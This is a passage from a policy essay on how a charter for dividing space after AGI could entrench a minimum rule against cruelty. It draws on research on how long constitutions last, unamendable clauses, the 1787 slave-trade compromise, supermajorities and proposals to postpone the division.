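These advantages disappear if one party is already strong enough to ignore the rest. Forethought argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence might become a de facto world government if its systems improved fast enough. The project would have to decide what rules its AI followed, and those rules could serve as the founding charter without a convention. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that a handful of AI companies now decide how much discretion AI decision-makers have. A minimum rule might therefore first appear in a company's instructions to its models.

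Whoever controlled such a project would know their position and lose nothing by refusing. They could impose a minimum rule on everyone without bargaining, or impose none, so the result would depend on their values.

Other countries would have the most influence over an AGI project early on, while it still needed things from them. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests that the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them. The paper says that many of the threats it lists look unlikely today, but that countries would probably act differently if they feared total disempowerment. If that is right, the best time to ask for a minimum rule may come years before anyone is ready to divide space.

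### Fanatics at the table

Excluding fanatics from the drafting would make it easier to agree on a good text, but people are less likely to defend a charter they had no part in. Burma's generals chose the drafters of the country's constitution and kept out the party that had won 80% of the seats at the last election. The resulting 2008 text gave the army a quarter of the seats in parliament and required more than three quarters of the votes for major amendments, so the army could veto any reduction of its own power.

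Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies for the first project. In a survey of 24 countries that it cites, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. But people can be open to a strongman without being fanatics, and the coalition would shut out most of humanity. One compromise would let every group bargain over how to divide resources but not over whether to permit torture. Groups outside the coalition would still have to live under the ban, and some would call it an imposition.

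### How long constitutions last

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that only half of constitutions last more than 19 years. Their working paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), covered 792 constitutions adopted since 1789, of which 192 were still in force. About 7% lasted less than two years, and only 19% could be expected to last 50.

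| Constitutions | Average lifespan |
|---|---|
| All | 17 years |
| Western Europe | 32 years |
| Asia | 19 years |
| Latin America | 12.4 years |
| Africa | 10.2 years |

Lifespans have also become shorter, from an average of 21 years up to the First World War to 12 years since.

Old constitutions are somewhat safer than young ones. Elkins's I-CONnect blog post *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) puts a constitution's yearly risk of ending at about 27 in 1,000 at age 15, when it peaks, and about 20 in 1,000 at age 50. The peak looks too low, because even a constant risk of 27 in 1,000 would leave half of constitutions in force after 25 years, not 19. In any case, these risks are far too high for a rule meant to last over cosmic periods. A rule with an even chance of lasting a million years would need a yearly risk below one in 1.4 million.

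Rules in a constitution can survive its replacement. Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced, so a good deal carries over. France has had more than a dozen constitutions since it adopted the Declaration of the Rights of Man in 1789, and its judges still apply the Declaration. But the Declaration had little legal force for most of that time, and a ban on torture that lapsed for a century would not protect the people living then.

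Flexible constitutions last longer. A constitution that was unusually easy to amend had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was unusually hard to amend. Part of the researchers' explanation is that a president who wants a third term will amend the constitution if he can and otherwise replace it. Several Latin American presidents amended theirs in the 1990s, whereas Getúlio Vargas declared Brazil's void in 1937 because it blocked his re-election.

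This result suggests making the charter easy to amend, apart from its minimum rule, so that a group with an ordinary grievance has no need to overthrow the whole thing. It does not show that the minimum rule should also be easy to amend, because the researchers count a constitution as surviving however many of its clauses have been removed. By that measure, a charter could survive for centuries after its members had removed the ban on cruelty.

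### Clauses that nobody may amend

Entrenchment means making a rule unusually hard or impossible to repeal, and its strongest form is a clause that forbids amending the rule. In *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017), the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai found such clauses in about 17% of the constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, 27% of those adopted from 1945 to 1988, and more than half of those adopted from 1989 to 2013.

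The best-known example is Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law. In 1933, after the Nazis had arrested or driven out many opposing deputies, the German parliament voted by the two-thirds majority required for constitutional changes to let Hitler's government make laws that departed from the constitution. The drafters therefore used Article 79(3) to bar any majority from amending some principles, including those of Article 1, which declares human dignity inviolable and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it.

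In 1977 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the dignity clause requires a prisoner serving a life sentence to have a realistic chance of release, which rules out the endless punishment that many survey participants endorsed. Article 79(3) is largely untested, since no government intent on cruelty has come to power under it. Germany has amended other parts of the Basic Law more than 60 times, so making some provisions permanent has not prevented changes to the rest.

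Governments have found several ways around unamendable clauses. Bolivia's constitution of 1828 forbade any amendment before 1838, but the country replaced it in 1831. Portugal's constitution of 1976 protected collective ownership from amendment, and in 1989 parliament amended the protecting clause itself. Honduras made its ban on presidential re-election unamendable, but in 2015 its Supreme Court set the ban aside, and the president won a second term two years later.

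In Roznai's theory, a parliament that amends a constitution uses a power the people have lent it, so it can't destroy what they placed beyond its reach. He accepts that no clause can stop the people themselves from writing a new constitution. That principle is reasonable for a country but dangerous for a share whose ruler can manufacture people. The ruler could create a billion minds that wanted a new constitution without the minimum rule and then hold a referendum. The charter should therefore bind each share whatever its population decides.

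### Rules that enforce themselves

In 1997 the political scientist Barry Weingast offered an explanation for why some rulers obey their national constitutions even though no external power enforces them. A ruler can abuse one group if the others stand aside, but he will lose power if they all resist together. Each group would like to stop him but will suffer without stopping him if it resists alone. A rule lasts when enough groups expect one another to resist a breach, because the ruler then expects resistance too and doesn't break the rule.

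A written constitution helps by making clear to everyone what counts as a breach. Elkins and colleagues give the example of Mexico, where presidents have kept to a one-term limit since the constitution of 1917 came into force. Mexicans respect that constitution, and anyone can see whether a president has left office. Brazil's constitution was only three years old when Vargas abolished it, and few people were ready to defend it.

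Suppose that a fanatical regime has ten neighbours and that seven of them have to act together to stop it. A neighbour will join if

pB > C

where B is what success is worth to it, C is the cost of joining, and p is the chance that at least six of the other nine join as well. If B is 10 and C is 4, it needs p to be above 40%.

| Chance that each of the others joins | Chance that at least six of nine join | Worth joining? |
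|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | No |
| 60% | 48% | Yes |
| 80% | 91% | Yes |

If neighbours start out thinking one another 80% likely to join, they all will, but at 50% none will. The charter can influence which happens by defining breaches that everyone can recognise. It should treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a breach in itself because refusal is obvious, whereas neighbours would argue about whether "extreme suffering" had occurred.

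Distance makes this kind of enforcement local. Neighbours ten light years apart can exchange a question and an answer in 20 years, but groups on opposite sides of the galaxy could not coordinate in any useful time. The groups in each cluster would have to police one another, and fanatics clustered with their friends would not do so. The founders could prevent that by mixing the shares so that no group had only allies as neighbours, though some groups would object to living beside people they despise.

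A deeper problem is that neighbours may lack a motive to enforce the minimum rule. In Weingast's model, groups defend each other partly because any of them could be the next victim. If space favours defence, a well-established neighbour has little to fear from a regime that torments minds inside its own borders. Strong defences make division more peaceful but remove this selfish reason for enforcement. Neighbours would have to act out of concern for the victims, which governments have seldom done on Earth. Automated enforcers would not need that motive if their makers gave them the right goals.

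### When entrenchment protected the slave trade

Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia told the American constitutional convention of 1787 that their states would not join a union that could end the import of slaves. The other delegates agreed that Congress could not ban the trade before 1808. Article V, which sets out how to amend the Constitution, also forbade any amendment to that clause before then, so one of the few unamendable rules in the new Constitution protected extreme cruelty.

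The delegates who demanded it knew what their future position would be. They came from slave-owning states, expected to profit, and did not fear becoming slaves themselves. Fanatics at a founding would be in a similar position, and could ask for an entrenched right to punish unbelievers as a condition of signing.

Defenders of the bargain can point out that Congress had no power to ban the trade before the Constitution either, and that South Carolina and Georgia might have stayed outside the union and kept importing people indefinitely. The clause also expired, and in 1807 Congress passed a ban that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. But South Carolina had reopened its trade at the end of 1803, and ships landed roughly 40,000 captive Africans there before the ban took effect. Slavery continued inside the country, and the number of enslaved people grew from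 about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860.

A permanent clause would have been far worse, and Congress approved one in 1861. The amendment, passed by two thirds of each house, would have barred any later amendment giving Congress power to interfere with slavery in the states. Its supporters hoped to prevent a civil war. A few states ratified it before the war made it irrelevant.

### Protections that can only grow

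Founders could guard against their own blind spots by allowing later generations to widen the minimum rule but never to narrow it. The American Convention on Human Rights of 1969 partly works this way. It lets members keep the death penalty, but they may not extend it to new crimes or bring it back once they have abolished it.

States can escape a treaty's rules by withdrawing from it. Trinidad and Tobago withdrew from the American Convention on Human Rights in 1998 to make executions easier to carry out. A charter with a one-way rule would have to keep the rule binding on parties that withdraw.

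Germany's constitution protects animals less securely than humans. Article 79(3) shields the human dignity clause from amendment, but it does not cover Article 20a, which parliament added in 2002 to protect animals, so a future parliament could repeal that article by the usual two-thirds majority. A charter that gives weaker protection to victims whom later generations recognise preserves part of the founders' mistake in leaving them out. Courts can also narrow a rule without changing its text, as the US Supreme Court did with the Voting Rights Act, so a one-way rule has to bind judges as well as legislators.

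Some additions could be wrong, and nobody would be able to undo them. A majority might come to believe that every thermostat feels pain, or a religious bloc might win recognition for an invisible being that suffers whenever someone blasphemes. For the ban on deliberate torment, such mistakes would usually do little harm, because protecting a thermostat from torment would prevent almost nothing that people have good reason to do. Recognizing the invisible being would be more dangerous, because protecting it would restrict what people may say. The charter should therefore accept only beings whose existence people outside the bloc can confirm. Duties that require substantial resources, such as providing better conditions for a kind of software, should remain reversible.

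### Scheduled review

Thomas Jefferson told James Madison in 1789 that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". He got the number from mortality tables, which suggested that about half the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 19 years. Coincidentally, half of constitutions now last at least that long. Madison replied that regular expiry would encourage factions and make property insecure.

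*How to make the future better* revives the idea for laws that AI could otherwise enforce indefinitely. MacAskill suggests that major laws and institutions should lapse unless someone reauthorises them, perhaps every 20 years or after a set amount of computation. The computation limit would suit a society of fast digital minds, who might live through many generations in 20 years. He cites Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began under interim agreements. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the organisation. Negotiations on a permanent version started after five years and took another four.

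Expiry suits a voting system or a plan for allocating galaxies, since the founders will probably get those wrong. But it would be terrible in a minimum rule against cruelty, because a torturer would only have to block one renewal. Even with a one-in-100,000 chance of failure at each 20-year review, the rule would have a 39% chance of lapsing within a million years. Reviews should be able to repair or extend the ban, which should stay in force if a review ends in deadlock.

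Expiry dates are better suited to exceptions to the ban. Canada's constitution lets legislatures override certain rights for five years at a time, and the override lapses unless they renew it. Renewal can be easy, as when Quebec extended the override for its ban on religious symbols in 2024. Still, an expiry date forces supporters of an exception to win approval again, and the slave-trade clause would have done more damage without one.

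### Supermajorities

The international project that Forethought describes would decide most questions by simple majority. Major decisions, including amendments to its treaty, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the nine founding members. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%.

With 52%, the United States could not pass a major change alone but could block one. It could therefore stop others from repealing a minimum rule that it supported, but if the first treaty had no such rule, nobody could add one without American consent. Companies could buy up to 23% of the equity, which would carry no votes. If they bought all of it and the vote count excluded it, the United States would have about 67.5% of the votes, just over two thirds, and only the requirement for other founders' consent would prevent it from passing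 major changes alone.

Forethought wants voting power fixed in advance because a country that could manufacture citizens might otherwise outvote everyone else. Fixing it would also stop a regime from gaining votes by creating victims. Forethought acknowledges that fixed weights can become very unfair as populations change.

High thresholds can also prevent a constitution from being changed. Lepore (2024), in *The Philosophy of Amendment*, describes the US Constitution as effectively impossible to amend since 1971. She attributes this largely to political polarisation and the rise of originalism, the doctrine that judges should follow a text's original meaning. Thirteen of the fifty states can block an amendment. If a charter needed similar agreement to protect a newly recognised kind of mind, a few groups that profited from its suffering could block the change. A safer charter would require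 a simple majority to extend protection and near-unanimity to remove it.

### Postponing the division

Founders who don't trust their own judgment could put off dividing space while people think further. MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) calls a society's situation "viatopia" when it has not yet chosen its destination but is well placed to reach one of the best futures open to it. He compares such a society to lost travellers who climb a hill to look around before choosing a direction. The long reflection is one version. In other versions, society might continue to develop and trade while keeping the risk of catastrophe very low and a wide variety of futures open.

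Postponement suits this subject because the people who propose division haven't settled what limits it should have. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill asks whether owners of space resources should be free to create beings that suffer egregiously, and says he has no good answers to that and related questions. He expects that, by default, whoever grabs distant resources first will keep them. He also thinks large-scale settlement may begin only a few years after leaders realise it is coming. One of his suggestions is that new space laws make travel beyond the solar system, or claims to resources there, conditional on international agreement.

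*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum post, argues that passing space treaties now could be a mistake if superintelligence would later help people write better ones. This is a good argument against deciding now who gets which galaxies. It is a much weaker argument against a treaty that only postpones the decision, or against a ban on torment, which few people are likely to regret once they are wiser.

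Delay loses very little territory, but it has political dangers. Someone has to stop early departures, and whoever has that power may not want to give it up. Temporary arrangements also tend to last. West Germany's founders called their text a Basic Law instead of a constitution because they meant it to serve only until reunification, and it is still in force. That turned out well for Germany, but an interim world government could last as long and be much worse. Fanatics could use the waiting period to win converts. Groups would also learn more about their own strength, and the stronger ones would have less reason to accept rules that protect the weak.

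A regime could cause suffering on an astronomical scale without leaving the solar system, so even if division is postponed, the minimum rule against cruelty would have to apply from the start of the waiting period.

South Africa settled its constitutional principles first and the details later. In 1993, negotiators from the apartheid government, the African National Congress and other parties agreed on an interim constitution and 34 principles that the permanent one had to respect, including universally accepted fundamental rights. An elected assembly then wrote the permanent text. The new Constitutional Court refused to certify the first version in September 1996 because parts of it did not meet the principles, and approved a revised version that December. The founders of an agreement to divide space could likewise ban extreme suffering at once, leave the allocation of galaxies to a later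 assembly, and let a court reject any allocation that weakened the ban. But the South African negotiators had not all won a free election, and some were protecting the interests of a minority that was about to lose power. Founders dividing space could also use fixed principles to protect their own interests, so they should fix very few.
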